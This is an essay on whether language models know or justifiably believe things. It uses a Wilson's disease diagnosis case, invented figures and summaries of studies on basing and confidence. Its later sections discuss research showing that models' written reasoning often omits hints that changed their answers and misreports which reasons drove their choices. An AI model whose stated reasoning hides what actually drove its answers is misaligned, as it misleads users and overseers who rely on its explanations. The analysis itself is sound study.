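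In another of BonJour's cases, Samantha is also clairvoyant, but she keeps believing what she does about the President's location despite strong evidence that he is somewhere else. Most reliabilists agree that she isn't justified, and they add a condition to exclude believers who ignore evidence against their beliefs. A model would resemble Samantha if it kept reporting the ring after learning that someone had painted it onto the photograph. This is a concern because the models that counted rabbits' ears hardly improved when researchers warned them about altered pictures.

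### Evidence, coherence and access to reasons

Conee and Feldman defend evidentialism, on which a belief is justified if it fits the evidence that the believer has at the time. This explains what is wrong with Norman, who has no evidence at all. It also means that the strength of the model's claim matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of patients with a tremor and abnormal liver tests have Wilson's disease, and that a brown ring appears in 90% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. The probability that the woman has the disease is then

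0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.65.

The model's "probably" fits this evidence, while "certainly" would not. If the woman had sent only the photograph, the starting figure might have been one in 30,000 instead of 2%. The probability would then be about 0.3%, and the same answer would be unjustified.

It is harder to say what evidence a model has. The photograph and the woman's description are in its context, but they support the diagnosis only together with general facts about copper and rings, which the model has to get from its weights. It can't consult the textbooks it learned these facts from. People are often in a similar position. A doctor may remember what the ring means without remembering where she learned it, and we don't usually say she has lost her justification. The model has enough evidence for its answer if we treat its weights as we treat her memory, but very little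 if we count only its context.

Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the believer's other beliefs. The diagnosis does well by this standard, because a build-up of copper would explain the tremor, the liver tests and the ring together. The usual objection is that fiction, such as the Sherlock Holmes stories, can be coherent too. Coherentists can answer that agreement counts for more when it comes from independent sources, such as witnesses who have never met. But the model had read about the tremor and the liver tests when it examined the photograph, and it may have described a vague shadow as a brown ring because a ring would fit with them. A researcher could check this by showing it the photograph in a new conversation, without the woman's symptoms or test results. If it no longer reported a ring, the coherence of its first answer would do much less to justify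 the diagnosis.

Access internalists think that a belief is justified only if the believer can find her reasons for it by reflection. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila 2024) defends a version of this view. For Hila, "reflective knowledge" requires a person to understand the basis on which a claim counts as true, or else to consistently assess how reliable her sources are. Hila argues that language models come close to meeting the reliabilist's standard but not this one, because they reliably pass on information but people worked out beforehand why it was true.

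This is plausible when a model tells someone that herons eat fish. It is less plausible for the diagnosis, because nobody had worked out beforehand that this woman had Wilson's disease. The model had to apply general information to a new case, and it can cite both the ring and the reason why rings matter. Someone who demands access to reasons will want to know whether the model can identify its own reasons or only produce good ones when asked, which is a question about the basing relation. Anyone who makes this demand must also say where it stops. If the model must have access to its reason, and also to what makes it a good reason, and so on, no human could meet the standard either.

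### Definitions of knowledge for language models

A justified true belief may still not be knowledge. Suppose the ring in the photograph is the edge of a tinted contact lens, but the woman happens to have Wilson's disease anyway. The model's belief would be true and, on some theories, justified, but it would be right by luck. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in 1963, and philosophers have proposed many definitions of knowledge since then.

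Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five definitions of knowledge to language models in *Defining Knowledge*. In all five, a model believes a claim if it assigns the claim high confidence compared with the alternatives. They also asked people to rate their agreement with everyday versions of the definitions on a scale from 1 to 5. The table counts 4 and 5 as agreement, and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

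| Definition | A model knows a claim if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | The claim is true, and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it and believes nothing that implies its negation | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | The claim is true, the model believes it, and the model or its inference is "partially interpretable" | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
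| Knowledge as basic | The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtue | The claim is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates what causes the belief | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | The model probably meets the true-belief definition for the claim and for its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

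They tried some of these on Llama 3 8B, a small, old model, with the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model's answers were that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. Fierro and colleagues conclude that its beliefs imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so by the true-belief definition it doesn't know that they are. It does know this by the prediction definition, which tolerates some failures. It also has a justified true belief, because it gave a correct step-by-step explanation when asked.

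The alleged contradiction is doubtful. "Mammals don't lay eggs" can be a generalisation with exceptions, like "lions have manes", and the model said in its explanation that some mammals lay eggs. The true-belief definition is also too strict for people. Under it, anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them. Crispin Sartwell, whose theory inspired this definition, makes the weaker claim that no belief stands in isolation.

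The justification definition has the opposite fault. Fierro and colleagues take "partially interpretable" to mean that the model can provide a rationale, which it may make up on the spot. A good explanation of why platypuses are mammals is evidence of propositional justification but not of doxastic justification. If researchers instead interpret the model by tracing an answer back to the training data, they may learn why the answer is trustworthy without the model having any reason for it.

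The knowledge-bank definition comes from Timothy Williamson's view that we can't analyse knowledge into simpler parts. But it leaves out a principle he accepts, that nobody can know a falsehood, so it isn't surprising that so few people liked it.

Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 volunteers recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts, although they describe the sample as 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists. About 53 respondents identified as philosophers, 38 as computer scientists, a few as both and 11 as neither. When asked whether language models know anything now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no, a difference of about one person. In both groups, more people thought that language models could know things in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists).

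The survey had a small, self-selected sample, and respondents were judging the models of 2024. The everyday version of the true-belief definition left out the requirement about consequences, so the survey didn't measure what people think of the full definition. Its most useful result is probably that both groups favoured definitions that require justification or intellectual virtue, while researchers who test models usually check only whether the answers are true.

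### Whether models need their own concept of knowledge

*The Epistemological AI Turn* (Krzanowski and Lipińska, 2026) argues that saying language models know things in the traditional sense is a category mistake. Knowledge in that sense is justified true belief, and the paper claims that models lack all three parts. It defines belief as a mental state that only humans and some animals have. It says that a model's step-by-step reasoning outlines how the model formed an answer, but not why it chose that answer or whether the answer is correct. It also argues that models can't check what they say against the facts because they have no contact with them.

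The argument about belief mostly follows from their definition, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks a machine could have beliefs. Their point about reasoning is partly right, since describing how someone reached a conclusion doesn't defend it. But a model's reasoning can also contain a defence. "Copper deposits cause rings like this one" is a reason to think the woman has Wilson's disease, whoever says it. Truth is a property of what a model says, not of the model itself, so a model can't lack truth in the way it might lack beliefs. They seem to be objecting mainly that models don't aim at truth or check for it.

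They set aside theories that depart from the traditional definition, and they admit that reliabilism allows for knowledge in animals and machines. Their conclusion is therefore narrower than it sounds. A reliabilist could accept everything they say about reflection and still hold that the model knows what disease the woman has.

The philosopher L. A. Paul has instead proposed developing a distinct concept of model knowledge. In Fierro and colleagues' survey, 33% of the philosophers and 44% of the computer scientists thought that knowledge should be defined differently for humans and non-humans. Krzanowski and Lipińska introduce the term "knowledgeS" for the structured text that models produce and the statistical patterns behind it. They describe it as different from human knowledge but not inferior to it. However, they doubt that redefining belief, truth and justification to suit machines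 would solve any problem.

That doubt is fair to raise about any concept of model knowledge, and it is a serious problem for knowledgeS. A false diagnosis can be as well structured as a true one, and it comes from the same kind of patterns, so we can't use the term to identify which of a model's answers to rely on. A more useful concept would require truth and exclude luck. For example, we could say that the model knows the woman's disease only if it would not have named that disease had there been no ring. Researchers could test this by removing the ring from the photograph. This concept would apply to models whether or not they have minds, but it would be close to some theories of human knowledge, so it isn't obvious that models need a concept of their own.

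### The model's justification and the user's

For the woman with the tremor, the more practical question is whether she is justified in believing what the model tells her, which doesn't depend on whether the model is justified. *Large Language Epistemology* points out that we trust a good textbook although we would never say it knows anything, whereas we don't trust a person who doesn't know what she is talking about. A model could, like the textbook, have no beliefs, and the woman could still have good reason to rely on it. Conversely, even if the model had weighed the evidence perfectly, her belief would be little better than a guess if she had picked the model at random and knew nothing about it.

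The comparison with a textbook is limited because nobody checked the model's answer before the woman read it, and nobody else will ever receive it. Editors and reviewers checked the textbook before it was sold, and thousands of other readers have used it. For the model, she can instead have evidence about how often it is right.

She then faces a milder form of the generality problem. If the company advertises that its model answers 95% of questions correctly, that figure gives her almost no reason to trust it about Wilson's disease. The most relevant row in the table, for blurred photographs, contains only ten questions. The model got six right, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 85%. The row above it is less specific but contains 40 questions, which puts the true rate between about 75% and 97%. Unlike a reliabilist, she doesn't need to find the one correct category, only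 a sensible estimate, and she can take several rows into account.

Hila accepts that people can reasonably rely on sources they don't fully understand, as long as they keep assessing how reliable those sources are. But Hila worries about what happens when everyone does this and nobody checks the reasons any more. Doctors who accept reliable answers without understanding them become less able to justify their own beliefs and to notice when an answer is wrong. Hila therefore recommends standards for individual users, for institutions and, where necessary, in law.

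In this case, the woman can check the diagnosis without resolving any question about the model. An eye specialist can examine her cornea under a microscope, and a laboratory can measure the copper in her urine. If both confirm the diagnosis, she will have good reason to believe it even if the model's answer was only a guess.

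## Whether a model's answers rest on its reasons

Suppose the ring in the woman's photograph was good evidence of Wilson's disease, and the laboratory confirms that she has it. The model may still have reached its diagnosis for a bad reason that had nothing to do with the ring. She signed her message "Ruth Wilson", and her surname could have made "Wilson's disease" the most likely words to come next.

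### Why the basis of a belief matters

The jurors Miss Knowit and Miss Not had the same good evidence, but only Miss Knowit based her belief on it. Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, gives a case that helps to explain why this matters. Barry has done very well in his papers and exams, but he believes he will get an A only because he hopes so. He would have been just as hopeful if he had done badly, so his good results do nothing to make his belief justified. (A reliabilist may ask only that a belief come from a reliable process.)

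A belief can also have a cause that isn't a reason. *Epistemic Reasons II* contrasts Bobby, who expects to meet an old friend because a fortune cookie said so, with Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. Bobby has a reason, though a bad one. The lesion explains why Jessie has her beliefs, but it isn't her reason for them. If the surname caused the model's diagnosis, we can ask whether it was a bad reason, like Bobby's fortune cookie, or only a cause, like Jessie's lesion.

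### What makes something the basis of a belief

On causal accounts, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes or sustains the belief. The simplest version is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives an example from Alvin Plantinga, in which a man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled and spills hot tea on his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his reason for thinking so.

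Kevin McCain avoids this problem by counting only direct causes. Roughly, a reason is a direct cause of a belief if changing the reason would change the belief even when every other relevant event stays the same. Once the man feels the pain, whether he saw Sylvia makes no difference to his belief. The drawback is that the basing relation no longer passes along a chain of reasoning. If the model inferred from the photograph that there was a ring, and from the ring that the woman had Wilson's disease, its diagnosis would not be based on the photograph, even though it depended on it.

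John Turri proposes instead that a reason must cause the belief in a way that shows one of the believer's habits of mind, such as taking experience at face value. *Epistemic Reasons II* objects that people can have bad habits they know about. If someone is sure that a thought has no bearing on her belief, it is hard to see that thought as her reason, even if it regularly triggers the belief.

Doxastic accounts start from this point and hold that whether a belief rests on a reason depends on whether the believer takes the reason to support it. Keith Lehrer argued for such a view with the case of a superstitious lawyer whose client has apparently committed eight murders. The lawyer believes that the client is innocent of the eighth because he trusts a card reading. He then finds a complicated argument for the same conclusion and sees that it is sound, but the crimes are so horrible that without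 the cards his emotions would stop him from believing the conclusion. Lehrer thinks the argument gives the lawyer knowledge although it doesn't cause his belief. Alvin Goldman finds this unconvincing, and he seems to be right, because the lawyer would have believed the same thing even if the argument had been full of mistakes.

Doxastic accounts also risk demanding too much, since a toddler has no concept of a good reason. A weaker account requires only that the believer treat something as a reason, which can be done without that concept. Ye combines the causal and doxastic approaches. On her account, the reason must cause the belief, and must do so because the believer thinks it supports the belief.

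Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes two further possibilities. A belief might be based on a reason if the believer would revise or give up the belief if she lost the reason, or if she would cite the reason when asked to defend the belief.

These accounts conflict if the surname alone produced the model's diagnosis, but the model cites the ring and would deny that a surname could be evidence of a disease.

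| Account | What the diagnosis is based on |
|---|---|
| Causal | The surname |
| Doxastic | The ring |
| Ye's combination | Nothing, because the model doesn't think the surname supports the diagnosis and the ring didn't cause it |
| What the believer would revise | The surname |
| What the believer would say | The ring |

Two of the accounts imply that the model based its diagnosis on the ring. This is the least plausible verdict, because the model would have made the same diagnosis from a photograph of a healthy eye. Taking something to be a reason may be necessary for basing, as Ye thinks, but it can't be sufficient. We therefore have to find out what caused the answer.

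### Changing a reason to see what happens

A researcher can edit the ring out of the photograph and change the signature to "Ruth Baker". If she tried every combination 100 times with each of three models, she might get the results below, which are invented. They show how often each model gave Wilson's disease as the woman's probable diagnosis. Whenever a model gave that diagnosis, it cited a brown ring.

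| Model | Ring, Wilson | No ring, Wilson | Ring, Baker | No ring, Baker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 3 | 91 | 2 |
| B | 90 | 89 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 92 | 88 | 90 | 3 |

Model A relies on the ring, as it claims. Model B relies on the surname, which strongly affects its answer but doesn't support the diagnosis. On a causal account, B's answer has a bad basis, so B resembles Bobby. On Ye's account, B resembles Jessie. B's diagnosis is unjustified on both accounts.

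The last column shows that either the ring or the name is enough for Model C to diagnose Wilson's disease. Removing only the ring or changing only the name hardly affects its answer, so someone who made one change at a time might conclude that it relies on neither. Under McCain's definition, which allows for such redundant causes, the ring is a basis for the answer. But C would still diagnose Wilson's disease in someone called Wilson who had no ring, so we shouldn't trust it much more than B.

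The answer should also change by the right amount. Suppose, as before, that 2% of patients with the woman's symptoms have the disease, and that a ring appears in 90% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. The probability of the disease is 65% with the ring, and without it

0.02 × 0.1 / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 0.002.

If a model's answer went from "almost certainly" to "probably" when the ring was erased, the model would be using the ring, but badly. The researcher should also erase something irrelevant, such as an eyelash, in case any edit to the photograph changes the model's answer.

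### Confidence under good and bad evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, ran a test of this kind by changing the evidence in a model's prompt. They took questions from two quizzes and a set of school mathematics problems, with passages that supported the right answers. They then altered the passages and recorded the model's answer and its confidence. Under the Bayesian rule they used, evidence E supports a claim H if P(H given E) is greater than P(H), counts against H if it is smaller, and is irrelevant if the two are equal.

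The table shows results for GPT-4o, the newer of the two models tested, on 200 science questions and 200 mathematics problems. "Coincidental" evidence led to the right answer for a bad reason. The evidence was a guess or a vague memory for science, and incorrect working with the correct final answer for mathematics.

| Evidence | Confidence, science | Accuracy, science | Confidence, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics |
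|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% | 92.4% | 24.0% |
| Supporting | 98.6% | 91.5% | 99.1% | 97.0% |
| Conflicting | 87.5% | 67.5% | 88.3% | 16.5% |
| Supporting, with some conflicting sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| Irrelevant | 86.1% | 70.0% | 89.0% | 19.5% |
| Coincidental | 90.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 54.0% |

GPT-4o's confidence mostly moved in the right direction, but by far too little. In mathematics, its accuracy varied by about 80 percentage points and its confidence by only 16. Irrelevant passages, taken from other questions in the same set, lowered its confidence when they should have left it unchanged. When Kim and colleagues used passages from a quite different field, confidence returned closer to its original level, so the models may have been responding to passages that looked relevant.

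In mathematics, conflicting evidence raised the confidence of the older model, GPT-3.5, from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. But the researchers measured its confidence in whatever answer it gave, and the Bayesian rule applies to confidence in one fixed claim. If GPT-3.5 accepted a wrong answer from the passage, it could reasonably become more confident in that answer and less confident in its original one. The study's conclusion that models lack justified beliefs by Bayesian standards is therefore too strong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't settle whether models have beliefs or knowledge.

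The coincidental evidence, incorrect working that ends in the right number, is more revealing because it is a real case of a bad reason that affects the answer. Given this evidence, GPT-3.5 got 84% of the mathematics problems right, compared with 95% when the working was correct, and was almost equally confident in both cases. It seems mostly to have copied the final number. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97% to 54%, so the working must have made a large difference to its answers. It may have detected the mistakes or followed them to a wrong result. Its lower confidence suggests that it detected at least some of them, as we would hope from a model that responds to the quality of its reasons. Both models are now old, and the study didn't test people.

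### Stated reasons and the pattern of choices

Unlike Kim and colleagues, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models for their reasons and compared these with the models' choices in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. In one of the study's three themes, a model had to choose which of two drugs would better improve patients' health over five years. Each drug was rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and neither was better on every attribute. The model answered in the form "B. Safety", naming its choice and then the most important attribute.

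For each model and theme, the researchers used 400 problems to estimate how much weight the model gave to each attribute. If d is the number of levels by which drug A beats drug B on an attribute, and β is the attribute's weight, then

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + sum of (β × d) over the four attributes.

Suppose β₀ is 0 and a model's weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.5 for durability. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, while drug B is two levels better on safety and one on durability, and the drugs are equal on adherence. The sum is 1.5 − 2 − 0.5 = −1, so the model should choose B about 73% of the time. If the model answers "B. Durability", its stated reason isn't the one that contributed most to its choice, which is safety.

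They then tested these estimates on 100 new problems in each theme, using GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without reasoning. The formula predicted 80.4% of the choices. In 61.0% of cases, the attribute the model named was the one that contributed most. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as how symmetrical the packaging was, the models almost never named the replacement.

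Many of the mismatches in the other 39% of cases seem to be close calls about which of two real reasons mattered more, so they do not show that the models invented their reasons. The named attribute differed from the top one 42% of the time when the two largest contributions were close, but only 11% of the time when they were far apart.

Freedman and Toni also took 314 cases in which the stated attribute wasn't the one with the largest estimated contribution, and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute with the largest estimate changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the stated one changed it in 36.0%. The formula was therefore better than the model at identifying what the choice depended on, but the stated attribute may often have mattered too. We can't tell exactly how often, because the models' choices also varied when the researchers reordered the same problem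 or asked it again. Some of the changes might have happened anyway, so the difference between the two percentages is more informative than either one alone.

Freedman and Toni conclude that these models have only a weak kind of belief, with limited ability to report what drives their decisions. That conclusion seems reasonable for simple choices by fairly small models. On a causal account, the models' choices rested on the drugs' attributes, even when the models misreported which attribute mattered most.

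### Correct actions with wrong explanations

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, makes the much stronger claim that models' outputs systematically lack a proper basing relation. In each of ten rounds, his main model, Claude Opus 4.5, received measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose a change, and saw the result.

In one task, the model had to make small programs run faster with only indirect information about what the processor was doing. In the other, it adjusted the training of a small image classifier and had direct access to the classifier's errors. An action counted as successful if it improved performance, and an explanation counted as successful if the measurement it referred to changed as predicted.

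| Task | Successful actions | Successful explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training a classifier | 60% | 90% |

In one example from the first task, the model predicted that its change would speed up the program by reducing how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory. The program ran about 1% faster, but the number of these failures hardly changed. In the second task, the model correctly diagnosed unstable training, but its remedy greatly increased the classifier's error.

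Chacón Sartori argues that in the first case the model's success didn't come from a sound explanation, and in the second its correct diagnosis didn't lead to success. Both points are true, but neither shows that the action wasn't based on the explanation. A hiker who misreads her map may turn left because of the mistake and reach the lake by luck. Her decision was still based on a false belief. Similarly, a doctor can prescribe a drug because of a correct diagnosis and find that it doesn't work.

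To show that the basing relation was missing, Chacón Sartori would have had to change the model's hypothesis and find that its action stayed the same. He didn't run this test. The model stated its hypothesis before it acted, so a researcher could replace "the processor can't find its data" with some other problem and let the model continue. If it still chose the same action, the hypothesis would have had no effect on its choice.

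The percentages also don't show how often the two kinds of success occurred together. When the model was speeding up programs, both could have occurred in as few as 13% of rounds or as many as 41%. In the other task, both must have occurred in at least half of the rounds.

He also argues that a longer history should help if the model based its actions on what it had learned, but its success rate fell from 33% with five rounds of history to 20% with ten. The effect varied greatly between programs, and one improved from 0% to 40%. Both averages are also far below the 72% he reports for the main experiment, and he doesn't explain the difference. The study gives good reason not to treat a fluent explanation as correct, but it doesn't show whether the model acted on its explanations.

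### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can misrepresent what produced the answer. It can leave out something that influenced the answer, such as the woman's surname, or include steps that had no influence.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether its answer changed. How often it changed varied widely between tasks.

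In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested newer models. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as that a professor thought the answer was A, and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. These models are no longer current, and the result shows only that their reasoning often left out the hint. A model may have used the hint and also relied on the reasons it wrote down, as model C relied on both the surname and the ring.

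Freedman and Toni's results suggest that reasoning first can make a stated reason more accurate. In all three themes, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B more often named the attribute that contributed most to their choices when reasoning was switched on. GPT-5-mini improved from 62% to 77% in the theme about choosing software. Ministral got worse in every theme, but its choices also became harder to predict, so the researchers' estimate of what drove them may have been less reliable. Chacón Sartori found that longer reasoning reduced mismatches between actions and explanations from 50% to 20%, but the model without longer reasoning achieved the largest increase in speed.

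### People who invent their reasons

People often misreport their reasons too. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. They explained their choice by its quality, and nearly all of them denied that its position could have mattered. A more extreme case is what psychologists call confabulation, in which some patients with brain damage sincerely give false explanations for what they have just done.

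Misreporting its reasons doesn't show that a model has none, since people have reasons and misreport them too. But this comparison doesn't make any particular answer justified. If a shopper believed that her pair was the best only because of where it lay, her belief was unjustified, and so was model B's diagnosis.

Muhammad tested Claude Sonnet, which discussed revising its view on banning AI companions but never clearly withdrew a claim. He considers a similar objection to this test, and admits that people seldom clearly withdraw their claims either and that his standard is strict. On a causal account, the model's answer counts somewhat in its favour. It had opposed a ban partly because companions comfort lonely people, and it said a ban would be easier to defend if companions turned out to harm mental health. To rule out agreeableness, he could have also given the model an irrelevant finding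 and checked that its view stayed the same.

Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an observer would. A model could easily do the same, since it has learned from many human explanations. This account fits the answers in the drug experiment particularly well, because the models named an attribute only after naming their choice. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers can help cause the answer, unlike a shopper's later explanation of her choice, because the model processes that text as it produces the answer.

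None of the three studies gave people the same tasks, so we don't know whether models misreport their reasons more often than people do. Finding out what an answer depended on is much easier with a model than with a person, though. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced shoppers as a group, but they couldn't have one shopper make the same choice again with the stockings rearranged. A researcher can give the model the woman's message again, with the same photograph and a different surname.
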